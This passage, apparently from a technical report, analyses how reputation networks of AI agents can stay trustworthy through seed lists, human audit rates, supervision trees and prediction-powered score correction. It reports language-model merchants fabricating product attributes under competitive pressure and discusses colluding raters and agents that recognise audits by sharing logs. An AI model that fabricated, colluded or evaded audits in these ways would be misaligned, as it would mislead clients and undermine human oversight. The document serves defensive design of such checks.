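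With these scores added, 2% to 3% of downloads were fake at every level of attack. That is about as low as possible, since good peers in the simulation passed on a fake file 2% of the time.

Donato and colleagues also tried following ratings backwards from the seeds, because the cheats in the original attack never rated good peers and so couldn't be reached that way. Cheats can get around this by rating a few good peers. The complaint scores kept fake downloads at 2% to 3% even when cheats did this. They worked less well against peers that sent bad files but rated others honestly, with up to 13% of downloads fake in those tests.

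The repair can also penalise many good peers when there are few attackers, if the network distrusts every peer with above-average badness or dishonesty. Careful tuning kept the proportion of good peers penalised below 3%. Donato and colleagues left for later work the problem of peers colluding to discredit honest ones. Accomplices would be well placed to do this because their good reputations give their complaints weight.

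A dishonesty score also can't distinguish an accomplice from an honest agent that M1 has fooled. That may be acceptable, because both are bad at choosing whom to endorse. A more serious problem is that clients can't complain about bad work they don't notice. Downloaders in the simulation could tell when a file was fake, but a client that can't read the target language may never find out that a translation is wrong. M1's badness and B's dishonesty then both stay at 0.

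### Who controls the seeds

Seeds give a few participants a lot of power. Yu and colleagues list several objections to a central authority that vouches for identities: it is hard to find one that everyone in the world trusts, its failure can bring down the whole system, and demands for payment or sensitive information may scare users away. A fixed list of seeds has at least the first two problems. It also favours incumbents, because agents the seeds already know get an early lead.

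One reply is that a network doesn't need a single list. Under SybilGuard, each participant runs its own checks, and under AgentValve, the trust available for a payment depends on who is paying. Kamvar and colleagues also suggest that peers can mix the common score with their own experience:

personal score = d × common score + (1 − d) × own rating

Here d is a number between 0 and 1. In the network with one attack edge, M1's common score is about 0.10. If M1 has done bad work for A, A's own rating of M1 is 0. With d = 0.5, M1's score for A then falls to 0.05. A can therefore avoid an agent that cheats only A and serves everyone else well.

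Several organisations could also publish scores from their own seeds. As long as every participant rates someone, averaging the organisations' EigenTrust scores gives the same result as running EigenTrust on the average of their seed lists. Suppose a translators' association and a patients' group each publish scores, and a hospital gives the first a weight of 70% and the second 30%. If an agent scores 0.04 with the association and 0.01 with the group, its score for the hospital is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.031. The hospital doesn't need to know the seeds or rerun EigenTrust.

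Competing lists make it easier to leave a bad authority, but each list needs its own vetting, and dishonest agents can look for the one that is easiest to get on. Many users will probably keep the list that comes with their software, so the company that sets the default may have almost as much power as a central authority. If an AI agent instead chooses its own seeds from its past ratings, nobody can impose a list on it, but its scores no longer start from human judgment.

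AgentValve also lets an agent without endorsements pay a non-refundable fee to receive an equal amount of trust capacity from a seed, as long as the seed's budget lasts. A $20 fee lets the agent take on $20 of work at a time, and satisfied clients can then add more capacity. This opens the market to agents that no seed has vetted, and attackers must pay a dollar for every dollar of capacity they get this way. But the capacity an agent buys doesn't reflect any human judgment of its work.

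## How often human auditors must check

People vet a seed once, but most trust then passes through ratings that nobody has examined. Human auditors can check those ratings directly, but only a sample of them. At ten minutes each, checking all 10,000 ratings from a single day would take about 1,670 hours.

The audit rate, p, is the probability that a person checks a given rating. The minimum rate depends on whether the audits are meant to make careful rating worth the effort, make bribes unprofitable, or catch a rater that lies occasionally.

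### Making careful rating worth the effort

Suppose a rater earns a reward W if an auditor checks its rating and agrees, nothing if the auditor disagrees, and a flat fee if nobody checks. Careful rating costs the rater c, for example in computing time. It also raises the chance of matching the auditor by Δ. The flat fee is the same either way, so the rater gains p × W × Δ from being careful and pays c. Careful rating is worthwhile if

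p ≥ c / (W·Δ)

With c = 1, W = 20 and Δ = 0.25, people must check at least 20% of ratings. Raising W to 100 lowers the minimum to 4%. For 10,000 daily ratings, that reduces checking time from 333 hours a day to 67.

Δ can be much smaller than a rater's skill suggests. If a careless rater is right 65% of the time, a careful one 90%, and the auditor always, Δ is 0.25. If the auditor is right only 80% of the time, Δ falls to 0.15 and the minimum audit rate rises from 20% to 33%. Δ can be smaller still when most of the work is good. If 95% of translations are good, a rater that calls them all good matches an accurate auditor 95% of the time. If a careful rater matches 97% of the time, Δ is only 0.02 and the minimum is 250%. An audit rate can't exceed 100%, so the network would have to raise the reward.

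### Making bribes unprofitable

Someone offers a rater b for a false rating. If a person checks that rating, they detect the falsehood with probability d, and the rater loses S. The expected loss is p × d × S, so the rater does better to refuse if

p ≥ b / (d·S)

A bribe of $2, a detection rate of 0.8 and a penalty of $50 give a minimum of 5%.

In both formulas, higher stakes can replace audits only up to a point, because a penalty can't exceed what the rater has to lose. If the rater's owner can replace its identity for $3, then S is 3, whatever the official fine, and the minimum audit rate rises to 83%. If a new identity costs less than $2.50, even checking every rating wouldn't make the bribe unprofitable.

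Large penalties also hurt honest raters, because auditors make mistakes. If an auditor wrongly condemns an honest rating 10% of the time, honesty reduces the chance of a penalty by 0.7 instead of 0.8, and the minimum audit rate rises to 5.7%. An honest rater then loses an average of 29 cents per rating to mistaken penalties, and will leave if it earns less than that per rating.

### Catching an occasional liar

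The risk of a penalty deters a rater from lying only if the rater takes that risk into account. Otherwise, people have to catch the lies through audits. If a rater lies in 10% of its ratings and people check 5% of all its ratings at random, each rating has a 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% chance of exposing the rater, even if every audit of a false rating detects the lie. The probability of catching the rater within n ratings is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which reaches 90% only after about 460 ratings.

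| Share of ratings that are false | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,302 | 460 | 114 |
| 1% | 23,025 | 4,605 | 1,151 |

The table gives the number of ratings needed for a 90% chance of catching the rater. At an audit rate of 5%, the rater tells about 46 lies by that point in either row. A rater that lies less often therefore tells about as many lies before people catch it, but spreads them over a longer period.

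These numbers are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that one disagreement with an auditor proves a rater lied. Suppose honest raters disagree with auditors 10% of the time. The liar's honest ratings also disagree at that rate, which brings its overall disagreement rate to 19%. To catch the liar with 90% probability while wrongly accusing only one honest rater in twenty, auditors would need to check about 120 of its ratings. At a 5% audit rate, the liar would have to submit about 2,400 ratings to be audited that many times.

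Even at the optimistic figure of 460 ratings, each rater requires 23 audits, or almost four hours of human work. For 1,000 raters, that is about 3,800 hours. Deterrence at the same 5% rate could affect all of them from their first rating, without anyone gathering evidence about each one.

### Flat fees or payment for agreement

A network could replace the flat fee for unchecked ratings with a reward for agreeing with other raters, a method called peer prediction, in the hope of needing fewer audits. Gao and colleagues proved that, under a certain condition, the flat fee requires no more audits than this alternative.

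The theorem applies if, in an imaginary case where careful rating takes no effort and nobody audits, all the raters could still settle on an effortless signal, such as length, and would all earn more that way than by rating honestly. Gao and colleagues checked schemes from twelve papers, and all the schemes met this condition, assuming that the effortless signal is spread evenly over the possible grades. The flat fee also gives a stronger guarantee than the hybrid. At a sufficient audit rate, honest rating is each rater's best choice whatever the others do. In the hybrid, honest rating is only the arrangement that pays the group best, and the raters still have to settle on it.

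The earlier example of research reports shows the difference. In it, careful readers are right 90% of the time and raters who judge by length are right 50% of the time. Careful reading again takes effort worth 0.2 points. Suppose a rater earns 1 point for matching an accurate auditor.

- **Flat fee.** The minimum audit rate is 0.2 / (1 × 0.4) = 50%.
- **One point for matching another rater on unchecked reports.** If everyone goes by length, each rater earns 0.5p + (1 − p). If everyone reads carefully, each earns 0.9p + 0.82(1 − p) − 0.2. Careful reading pays the group better only if p is above 66%.
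- **The same hybrid, when the others already go by length.** A rater that starts to read carefully loses half its matches on unchecked reports. It gains from switching only if p is above 78%.

*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes CrowdGrader, an early version of the hybrid that students used to grade one another's homework. Part of each student's mark depended on how well their grades agreed with their classmates'. In one class of 83 students, more and more of them gave top grades to everything, until 60% did so on the thirteenth assignment. Students who graded carefully lost marks for disagreeing. Inflated grading fell sharply after an announcement that the instructor would penalise it, but the new procedure didn't work and the inflated grades came back.

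CrowdGrader then let instructors grade some submissions themselves and compared students with the instructor where possible. In de Alfaro and colleagues' model for setting the audit rate, the instructor must check each student with 50% probability if a review takes five minutes. The required probability falls to 25% if unchecked students get a fixed reward instead of being compared with classmates. De Alfaro and colleagues keep the comparison partly for fairness, since otherwise only students who were checked could lose marks. They also argue that it extends the instructor's influence to unchecked students, though this helps only once the classmates grade honestly.

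Human auditors can save work by checking items that several agents have rated. In the peer-grading example, each student grades five submissions, so an instructor who grades one submission checks every student who graded it. In a class of 100, the instructor can have a 50% chance of checking any given student by grading 13 submissions. Likewise, if five agents have rated the same translation, one audit checks all five.

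On 93 assignments before the change, 24.3% of students gave only top grades, compared with 11.3% on 31 assignments where instructors also graded. De Alfaro and colleagues conclude that collusion effectively ceased, which seems too strong. Instructors confirmed only 73.3% of the top grades to within 10%, and they chose whether to grade, so the two groups of classes may have differed in other ways.

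### The reply from Spot Check Equivalence

Xu and colleagues dispute that peer prediction generally makes things worse. They propose measuring a peer-prediction scheme by its spot check equivalence, the share of items that people would have to audit to motivate raters equally well without peer prediction. A value of 0 means that the scheme motivates raters no better than random pay, and 1 means that it does as well as auditing everything. They compare schemes by the total payment needed to sustain a given level of effort when raters' pay depends on their rank.

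In their simulations, the value rises quickly with how much effort the raters already make. If everyone makes little effort, a careful rater is compared with noise, so its score barely reflects its care. At moderate effort, the simple agreement scores mentioned earlier did best, while several more complex schemes were worth slightly less than 50% auditing. Some of these improved when each rater had more tasks, because the schemes could then better estimate how two raters' reports are related.

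They object to fixed payments because a larger reward can make the required audit rate arbitrarily small. This is true, but it doesn't necessarily reverse the comparison. If a match with an auditor earns 10 points in the research-report example, fixed payments require an audit rate of 5%. The hybrid requires 9% to make careful reading earn the group more, and 16% to break up a group that judges by length.

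Their sharper objection is that the theorem's condition nearly assumes its conclusion. If careful rating took no effort, any audit rate above zero would be enough with a flat fee, but under the theorem's condition, peer prediction alone would still favour the effortless signal. A scheme that meets the condition therefore has a spot check equivalence of 0 from the start.

This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a general verdict on peer prediction. But the theorem's condition is realistic for AI raters, because they share errors and tastes that the careless raters in Xu and colleagues' simulations lack. The simulations also assume that all raters honestly report what they observe. Until a network has evidence that its raters fit these assumptions, paying a flat fee for unchecked ratings is safer. Agreement scores might help careful raters stay that way, but the simulations give little reason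 to expect the scores to reform a careless group.

### Choosing which ratings to check

Uniform audits waste effort when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) lets the audit rate depend on the verdict. In its main example, 80% of items are good, raters and auditors are each right 90% of the time, and the reward for matching an auditor is worth 25 times the effort of rating carefully. A rater that calls everything good matches the auditor 74% of the time, while a careful one matches 82% of the time. The difference, Δ, is only 0.08, so a uniform audit rate would have to be 1 / (25 × 0.08) = 50% to justify the effort.

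Unchecked raters earn nothing in the model, so checking "bad" verdicts more often gives raters more chances to earn a reward for finding faults. The optimal checking rates are 10% of "good" verdicts and 29% of "bad" ones. At these rates, a lazy rater earns a reward on 7.5% of items whether it always says "good" or always says "bad". A careful rater earns one on 11.5%, and the extra 4 percentage points are just enough to offset its effort.

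The direction reverses if the network pays everyone by default and penalises mismatches. Lazy raters then prefer "good" because it seldom leads to a mismatch, so auditors have to check that verdict more often. With the same numbers and a penalty of 25, solving the equivalent equations gives:

| Payment rule | Audit rate for "good" | Audit rate for "bad" | Audits per item with one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
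| Same audit rate for both verdicts | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reward only for a confirmed match | 10% | 29% | 15% |
| Flat fee, with a penalty for a mismatch | 29% | 10% | 24% |

Zarkoob and colleagues calculate that an auditor must examine 18% of items when each has three raters, and 23% when each has ten. The workload rises because a larger group is more likely to include a "bad" verdict. The optimal rule sometimes ignores an audit that has already taken place. If an auditor examines an item because one rater called it bad, the rule doesn't always use the result for the raters who called it good, because that would reward "good" too often.

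Varying the rate can also make audits work where a uniform rate can't. If the reward is only ten times the cost of effort, a uniform rate would have to be 125%, which is impossible, but Zarkoob and colleagues' scheme needs rates of only 25% and 72%. However, the designer has to know how common good work is and how accurate the raters are. The proof covers only two possible verdicts, and varying the rate doesn't reduce auditing if raters give both verdicts equally often.

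**Targeting by stakes.** A dishonest agent will probably pay more for a good rating when it can win a larger contract. Suppose it offers the rater a bribe worth 10% of the contract, with d = 0.8 and S = $50 as before. A $20 contract then requires an audit rate of 5%, and a $200 contract requires 50%. If 95% of contracts are worth $20 and the rest $200, targeted audits cover 7.25% of ratings, whereas a uniform rate would have to be 50%. For contracts above $400, the bribe exceeds $40 and no audit rate is enough, so the network would have to require a larger deposit from anyone who rates such work.

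A network can publish these rates, but raters must not know which items people will check. de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, warn against relying on test items with known answers, because workers can compare their assignments and see which items recur. AI agents that share logs could do this almost instantly. Drawing the audit sample after raters submit their ratings is safer, although agents may recognise audits in other ways, which a later section covers.

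### Letting checked raters check others

With direct audits, human work grows in proportion to the number of raters. de Alfaro and colleagues propose a supervision tree that keeps it constant. A person is at the top, with raters in levels below:

1. Each rater at the bottom rates a small set of items, say ten.
2. A rater one level up rates one randomly chosen item from each of ten raters below it. The lower raters don't know which item it shares with them.
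3. The same pattern repeats up to the top, where the person assesses one item from each of the ten highest raters.
4. A rater pays a penalty if it disagrees with the rater, or the person, directly above it.

With four levels of AI raters, ten human assessments cover 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 raters. Everyone rates items in the ordinary way, so the tree needs no special reviewers.

The obvious worry is that standards will slip a little at each level. De Alfaro and colleagues show that they needn't if the penalty C is large enough:

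C ≥ k·m / (1 − 2ε)

Here k is the number of items per rater, ε is the acceptable error rate, and m is the marginal cost of accuracy per item near that rate. The factor k appears because the rater above checks only one of the k items. The factor 1 − 2ε allows for mistakes by that rater. If ε is 10%, k is 10, and reducing the error rate by one percentage point costs 0.02 per item, then m is 2 and the penalty must be at least 25. If the rater above were perfect, 20 would be enough. The penalty of 25 is enough at every level of a tree of any depth. The result also holds when raters differ in skill, as long as they are good enough on average, though the penalty can't make unskilled raters accurate.

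The raters need to know which level they are on. If they don't, they may all call everything good, because each rater has only a 10 in 11,110 chance of being checked by a person, and otherwise the rater above would also say "good". If they know their level, the highest raters know that a person will check them, so they rate carefully. The second level can work this out and rates carefully too, and so on down the tree.

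This reasoning could easily fail for AI agents. De Alfaro and colleagues assume that any rater can find the right answer with enough effort, and that raters at different levels make independent errors. If the top ten raters like polished translations and can't see the mistakes in them, human checks will sometimes penalize them but won't make them better judges. The raters below will then do best by matching their preferences. A captured rater at the top is also more dangerous than one lower down, because 1,110 others depend on it directly or indirectly. Having people also check a small random sample at every level could reduce both problems, but it would give up some of the savings.

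### Whether AI agents respond to penalties

All these models assume that raters weigh costs against expected rewards and change their behaviour accordingly. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this assumption in a simulated marketplace. Thirty merchants, each run by a language model, wrote product listings over six rounds. The researchers took the products from real catalogues, showed each merchant only some of a product's true attributes, and counted any added attribute that wasn't in the full record as a fabrication. They ran thirty versions of the market with each of four language models.

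Merchant models that were told to be honest but pressured to compete still made up 63% to 80% of the attributes they added.

The marketplace therefore lowered a merchant's reputation when buyers complained, which reduced its sales. The reduction was

g × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, r is the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, and g sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, about 7.5%, protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. With λ at about 3.6, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with a reputation of zero. This is meant to compensate for the lighter scrutiny that buyers give trusted sellers. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty without a threshold.

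To see what changed the merchants' behaviour, Yang and colleagues compared four conditions:

| Reputation penalty | Note to the merchant | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Baseline |
| No | General advice to reflect | Almost none |
| Yes | General advice to reflect | Almost none |
| Yes | After a fall in its score, advice to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what may have hurt them | Large reduction |

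The penalty alone barely affected fabrication. With the specific note and a memory that kept the lesson for later rounds, the fabrication rate fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and by 17 and 34 points for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Without the memory, merchants began to fabricate again once their reputation recovered. When the link between fabrication, reputation and sales was explained in every round, merchants talked about correcting themselves but still fabricated about half of the attributes they added.

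Yang and colleagues attribute the reduction to self-interest, because the merchants fabricated freely when doing so carried no penalty. But when they showed the note in every round, merchants became more honest even in markets without a penalty. The wording may therefore have caused much of the reduction, with the penalty mainly determining when the note appeared. A condition in which merchants received the specific note at the same times without having lost any reputation would have separated the two explanations, but they didn't include one.

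The title is also slightly misleading about how little the method needs to know. The marketplace never checks an individual claim, but it relies on three things:

- **Informative complaints.** Misled buyers must complain clearly more often than satisfied ones. The simulation guaranteed this by generating complaints from the true amount of fabrication.
- **A baseline for mistaken complaints.** The marketplace can estimate this from the merchants with the fewest complaints, provided that nearly honest merchants are the largest group.
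- **The effect of reputation on scrutiny.** Yang and colleagues assumed how much less often buyers would complain about trusted sellers, and suggest that future work could estimate it from audits.

Even when these requirements are met, some fabrication goes unpunished. If satisfied buyers complain 5% of the time and misled buyers 30%, a merchant can fabricate 10% of its added attributes and keep its complaint rate exactly at the 7.5% threshold. The first requirement is probably the hardest to meet when the buyers are AI agents. In a separate test, all four models preferred listings with fabricated features to honest ones, and an agent that never notices it was misled won't complain. Human complaints could anchor the scores, but only for faults that people notice.

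This is limited evidence about raters, because the merchants were describing products, not judging other agents, and all four models date from 2024 or 2025. But the results suggest that putting c, W and S into the formulas isn't enough to make an agent respond. The agent also has to learn that it lost something, connect the loss to what it did, and remember the connection next time.

A network could instead aim the incentives at the agent's operator, who receives the money and can change the agent's model, instructions or memory. The formulas may describe operators better than agents, because a company can calculate whether careful rating is profitable. But an operator might take weeks to react, and its agent could issue thousands of ratings in the meantime. If one operator runs many agents, the formulas also have to count its costs and potential losses across all of them.

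The network can test whether more frequent audits lead to more careful ratings. It could randomly assign raters to an announced audit rate of 5% or 20%, wait long enough for operators to react, and then have people assess equally large random samples of ratings from each group. If the 20% group isn't more accurate, the extra audits aren't encouraging care. The network then has to rely on finding and removing bad raters, which takes hundreds or thousands of ratings per bad rater.

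## Combining human and AI ratings in one score

A network can also use audits to correct the score of the agent whose work was rated. Suppose a translation agent has 10,000 pass-or-fail ratings from peers, and 90% are passes. People audit 200 of the rated translations, chosen at random. Peers passed 91% of those 200, but people passed only 78%. A score meant to reflect human judgment should therefore be close to 0.78.

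### Four ways to weight the two sources

Four common methods give very different scores for this agent. The last column shows the scores if the number of peer ratings grows to a million with the same averages, while people still audit only 200 translations.

| Method | 10,000 peer ratings | 1,000,000 peer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Count each human verdict as 100 peer ratings | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Weight each AI rater by its record in audits | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
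| Let the human verdict override the peer rating on audited items | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correct the peer average by the gap on audited items | 0.77 | 0.77 |

**A fixed multiplier** on human verdicts fails because AI ratings are so much easier to produce that they can outnumber the verdicts by any factor. If each human verdict counts as much as w peer ratings, n verdicts have wn / (wn + N) of the weight in a score with N peer ratings. With w = 100, the 200 verdicts have 67% of the weight against 10,000 peer ratings, but only 2% against a million. The operator could restore the 67% by raising the multiplier to 10,000, but then a single human verdict would have 99.8% of the weight in the score of a new agent with twenty peer ratings. Colluders can also deliberately dilute the human verdicts by adding more ratings, so human ratings with a fixed multiplier aren't a human anchor in the sense of the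 first section.

Reserving half the weight for people, as in the first section, prevents the dilution. But it gives this agent a score of (0.90 + 0.78) / 2 = 0.84, and further audits wouldn't bring it closer to 0.78.

**Weighting raters by their record** helps when some raters are better than others. If raters make independent errors, the best weight in a pass-or-fail vote is ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the probability that the rater is right. A rater that is right 95% of the time then counts about 3.5 times as much as one that is right 70% of the time. But weighting can't remove an error that all the raters share, because a weighted average always falls between its lowest and highest inputs. If one rater passes 88% of the agent's translations and another passes 92%, every weighting gives a score between 0.88 and 0.92, even if both raters are too lenient.

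**An override** corrects individual items, so it is the right rule for deciding whether to accept or pay for a particular translation. But it changes only 200 of the 10,000 ratings, so the score falls only from 0.900 to 0.897. A harsher version bars an agent after a single human "fail". If auditors wrongly fail 2% of good work, an agent that never makes a mistake has a 98% chance of being barred within 200 audits.

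**Correcting the average** is the only one of the four that applies what people found in the sample to the ratings they didn't check.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe this correction for scientists who have a few reliable measurements and a large number of machine-learning predictions. Survey statisticians had long used the same formula for averages, under the name "difference estimator". If A is the AI rating of an item and H is the human verdict, then

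score = (mean of A over all N items) + (mean of H − A over the n audited items)

For the translation agent, this is 0.90 + (0.78 − 0.91) = 0.77. The result is slightly below the human average of 0.78 because the audited translations seem to have been a little better than the rest. Peers passed 91% of them, compared with 90% overall.

The uncertainty comes from both terms:

variance = (variance of H − A) / n + (variance of A) / N

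To calculate it, one needs to know how often peers and people disagreed. In this example they disagreed on 15% of the audited translations, or 30 of the 200:

| | People passed it | People failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Peers passed it | 154 | 28 |
| Peers failed it | 2 | 16 |

H − A is −1 for the 28 translations that only peers passed, +1 for the two that only people passed, and 0 for the rest. Its mean is −0.13 and the mean of its square is 0.15, so its variance is 0.15 − 0.13² = 0.133. The variance of the peer ratings is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The variance of the score is therefore

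0.133/200 + 0.09/10,000 ≈ 0.00067

The square root of this variance gives a standard error of 0.026. The corrected score is 0.77, with a 95% margin of ±0.05 (1.96 standard errors).

The 10,000 peer ratings saved about 50 human audits, or roughly eight hours of work. Human verdicts alone have a variance of 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172 per item, so without any AI ratings, people would need about 250 audits instead of 200 to get the same margin of error. Collecting a million more peer ratings would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 audits.

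The main attraction of the method is that it doesn't require the AI raters to be accurate or independent. They may share an error, share a taste or be colluding, and the correction still works, provided that the audited items are a random sample and the human verdicts are right. But it has some other requirements:

- **The ratings must not depend on the audits.** If raters see the human verdicts and then revise their ratings of those items, the gap on audited items shrinks while the gap elsewhere stays the same. The network should fix the ratings before anyone audits them.
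- **The sample must be large enough.** If peers and people disagree on 10% of items, there is a 12% chance that 20 audits will find no disagreement at all. The formula would then give a margin close to zero, which is far too confident.
- **The audited work must resemble the work being scored.** Last year's gap may not apply to this year's translations, a problem for the next section.

### When AI ratings save more work

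The saving depends on how much the gap between AI and human ratings varies from item to item, not on how large it is. If AI raters on a 100-point scale always scored translations 30 points too high, a few audits would reveal the gap and the network could subtract it from every rating. In the pass-or-fail example, peers passed 28 of the 44 translations that people failed, so a peer "pass" does little to predict what a person would conclude.

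Suppose instead that peers passed 80% of the translations and people 78%, and that the two groups disagreed on only 4%. The variance of the gap would fall from 0.133 to about 0.04, and 200 audits would give an estimate as precise as 800 human verdicts alone.

The formula can also be worse than ignoring the AI ratings, if they are mostly noise. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a tuning parameter, λ, that determines how much the AI ratings count:

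score = λ × (mean of A over the unaudited items) + (mean of H − λA over the audited items)

With λ = 0 this is the human average, and with λ = 1 it is essentially the earlier formula. The best λ depends on how closely the AI ratings follow the human ones. For the translation agent it is about 0.72, which gives nearly the same score, 0.773, with a slightly smaller margin.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that at the best λ the combined estimate is never less precise than human verdicts alone. In practice the operator has to estimate λ from the audits, so this is only approximately true. The paper also shows that when AI ratings greatly outnumber audits, the share of human work saved is about the square of the correlation between the human and AI ratings. In the example, the correlation is 0.51, so the saving is about 26%. Because the correlation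 is squared, a rater that reliably prefers bad work is as useful as one that reliably prefers good work, as long as λ can be negative.

Under this rule, many respectable agreement rates are much less useful than they seem. Suppose raters choose the better of two answers, and each answer wins half the time. If an AI rater agrees with people at a rate q, the correlation between their ratings is 2q − 1. A rater that agrees 64% of the time saves about 8% of the human work, and one that agrees 78% of the time saves 31%. Saving 80% requires 95% agreement.

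Clients often want to know which of two agents is better. Gao, Sicilia and Shi apply the same correction to the difference between two systems' scores on the same inputs. They tested it on six machine-translation datasets and found that using the same inputs for both systems was generally more efficient than using different ones. If two translation agents do the same jobs, a difficult text affects both and its difficulty largely cancels out. Peer raters' shared bias towards polished prose also cancels out if both agents write equally polished prose. If only one agent's prose is polished, the raters favour it unfairly and the audits have to correct for that.

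With few audits, the usual margin is unreliable for comparisons too. The same paper offers an alternative, a permutation test that avoids the normal approximation but requires the differences to be symmetric around their mean.

### Why the sampling probabilities must be known

The correction fails if people audit whatever comes to their attention. Suppose clients send disputed translations to human reviewers, and peers overrate those by 40 percentage points. Applying that gap to all 10,000 translations would lower the agent's score too far, because the reviewers saw only its worst work. Fixing this later would require strong assumptions, because undisputed translations had no chance of being audited, so their gap is unknown.

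An operator may still have good reasons to audit some items more often, such as translations of medical or legal documents. This is fine if every item has a known chance of an audit that is greater than zero. Each audited gap then counts in inverse proportion to that chance:

score = (1/N) × [sum of A over all items + sum of (H − A)/π over audited items]

Here π is the probability that people audit that item. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 translations are risky and the other 8,000 are routine. People audit 5% of the risky translations and 1.25% of the routine ones, which gives 100 audits of each kind. Peers overrate the risky translations by 0.37 on average and the routine ones by 0.07.

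| | Translations | Audits | Each audit stands for | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 2,000 | 100 | 20 translations | −0.37 |
| Routine | 8,000 | 100 | 80 translations | −0.07 |

A plain average of the 200 gaps is −0.22, which would give a score of 0.68. The weighted average gap is (2,000 × −0.37 + 8,000 × −0.07) / 10,000 = −0.13, and the score is again 0.77.

Very small audit probabilities make the score unstable. If people audit a translation that had a 0.1% chance of being audited, it counts as 1,000 translations, so one disagreement moves the score by 0.1. Setting a minimum audit probability for every translation prevents this.

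### Choosing what people check

Within those limits, an operator can try to choose the most informative audits. Auditing the items on which AI raters disagree can be worse than choosing at random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best audit probability is proportional to the standard deviation of the human verdict, given everything known before the audit. If a translation has a 50% chance of passing human review, the standard deviation is 0.5. If it has a 98% chance, the standard deviation is 0.14. The first translation should therefore be about 3.6 times as likely to be audited as the second.

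Disagreement among AI raters is a poor guide to which human verdicts are hard to predict, because AI raters can disagree about a translation that people would obviously pass. The method therefore estimates this from earlier audits. It also gives every item a minimum probability of being audited and reweights the results.

Gao, Hu and colleagues compared ways of choosing audits in a simulation with 10,000 items and three AI judges. Human verdicts were much harder to predict for a fifth of the items. To reach a margin of ±0.03, their rule needed 10.4% fewer human labels than uniform sampling. Choosing items on which the judges were undecided on average did about as well as uniform sampling, and choosing items on which they disagreed with one another did markedly worse.

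They also made the judges much less reliable, for instance by raising the correlation of their errors from 0.16 to 0.82, or by having all three fail on the same 8% of items. The intervals still contained the true value at least as often as promised, because their validity comes from the random audits and not from the judges. (The theory assumes that human labels contain no errors and that the kind of work doesn't change.)

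They then tested the full method on three sets of real human labels. The target was a margin of ±0.05:

| What the labels measure | Labels needed | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| How often an AI judge agrees with people about chatbot answers | 870 | 1,100 |
| Average political leaning of news articles | 483 | 566 |
| Share of headlines that contain misinformation | 616 | 742 |

These totals are high because the margins hold however often someone looks at the results. If someone planned to look only once, an ordinary random sample of about 360 human labels would give the same margin as in the first row. Choosing audits cleverly gives a modest gain, so uniform sampling is a sensible default for an operator that doesn't want to maintain a second prediction model.

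### AURA

AURA has a different aim. It tries to correct individual AI verdicts, not to estimate an average. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, start with an AI judge that has chosen the better of two answers many thousands of times, and a few comparisons that people have verified. The method then repeats four steps:

1. It trains a small model to predict whether a person would agree with the judge's choice.
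2. It adjusts each prediction using similar comparisons, especially ones that people have verified.
3. It spreads evidence from reliable comparisons to similar uncertain ones, with a limit on how much can spread in each round.
4. It sends the comparisons with the highest priority to people. Priority depends mainly on how uncertain the prediction is, how much the label would affect the model, and how different the comparison is from those already verified.

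The benefits depended heavily on the judge. These are the results for coding questions:

| Judge | Comparisons | Human labels | Agreement with people before | After AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2,949 | 101 | 63.9% | 67.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2,820 | 97 | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,884 | 279 | 53.7% | 77.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 8,240 | 262 | 50.3% | 72.9% |

For GPT-5.4, the gain is about 97 comparisons, or roughly one per human label. That is more than the 36 or so that would be corrected by replacing the judge's verdict on 101 random comparisons with human labels, but far too few to automate the audit. For the small Qwen model, the gain was almost eight comparisons per label. A random forest, a standard prediction method, reached only 59.2% on the Qwen data with 1,777 human labels.

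The choice of comparisons explains little of this. In a test with Gemini-2.5-Flash, the complete method gained 3.33 percentage points and the same method with randomly chosen comparisons gained 2.80, a difference of about 15 comparisons out of 2,820. Across five runs of the main Gemini experiment, results varied by 2.84 points, so the advantage over random choice could easily be noise. When the researchers left the model in step 1 untrained, random choice did better. Removing step 3 had a much larger effect, reducing agreement to 53.4%, well below where it had started.

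AURA also complicates scoring because it always picks the comparisons with the highest priority. The others have no known chance of an audit, so the reweighting formula can't use the results. An operator could have people label some comparisons that AURA picks, to improve the AI verdicts, and separately audit a random sample that AURA never sees. The operator would then use the random sample to correct the remaining errors.

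This combination could help a lot with weak judges. If each answer wins half the time, increasing Qwen's agreement from 53.7% to 77.7% raises the share of human work saved from about 1% to 31%. For GPT-5.4, the share saved rises only from 8% to 12%.

### A thousand agents

These calculations are for one agent. If each of 1,000 agents needs 200 audits, the network needs 200,000. At ten minutes each, that is about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for seventeen people.

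The usual answer is to pool the audits by rater. If 50 AI raters do all the rating, 200 audits per rater come to 10,000, a twentieth of the total. For each rater, the network builds an error table with two numbers: how often it passes work that people pass, and how often it passes work that people fail. Suppose these are 95% and 30% for one rater. If people would pass a share h of an agent's work, this rater will pass

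0.95h + 0.30(1 − h)

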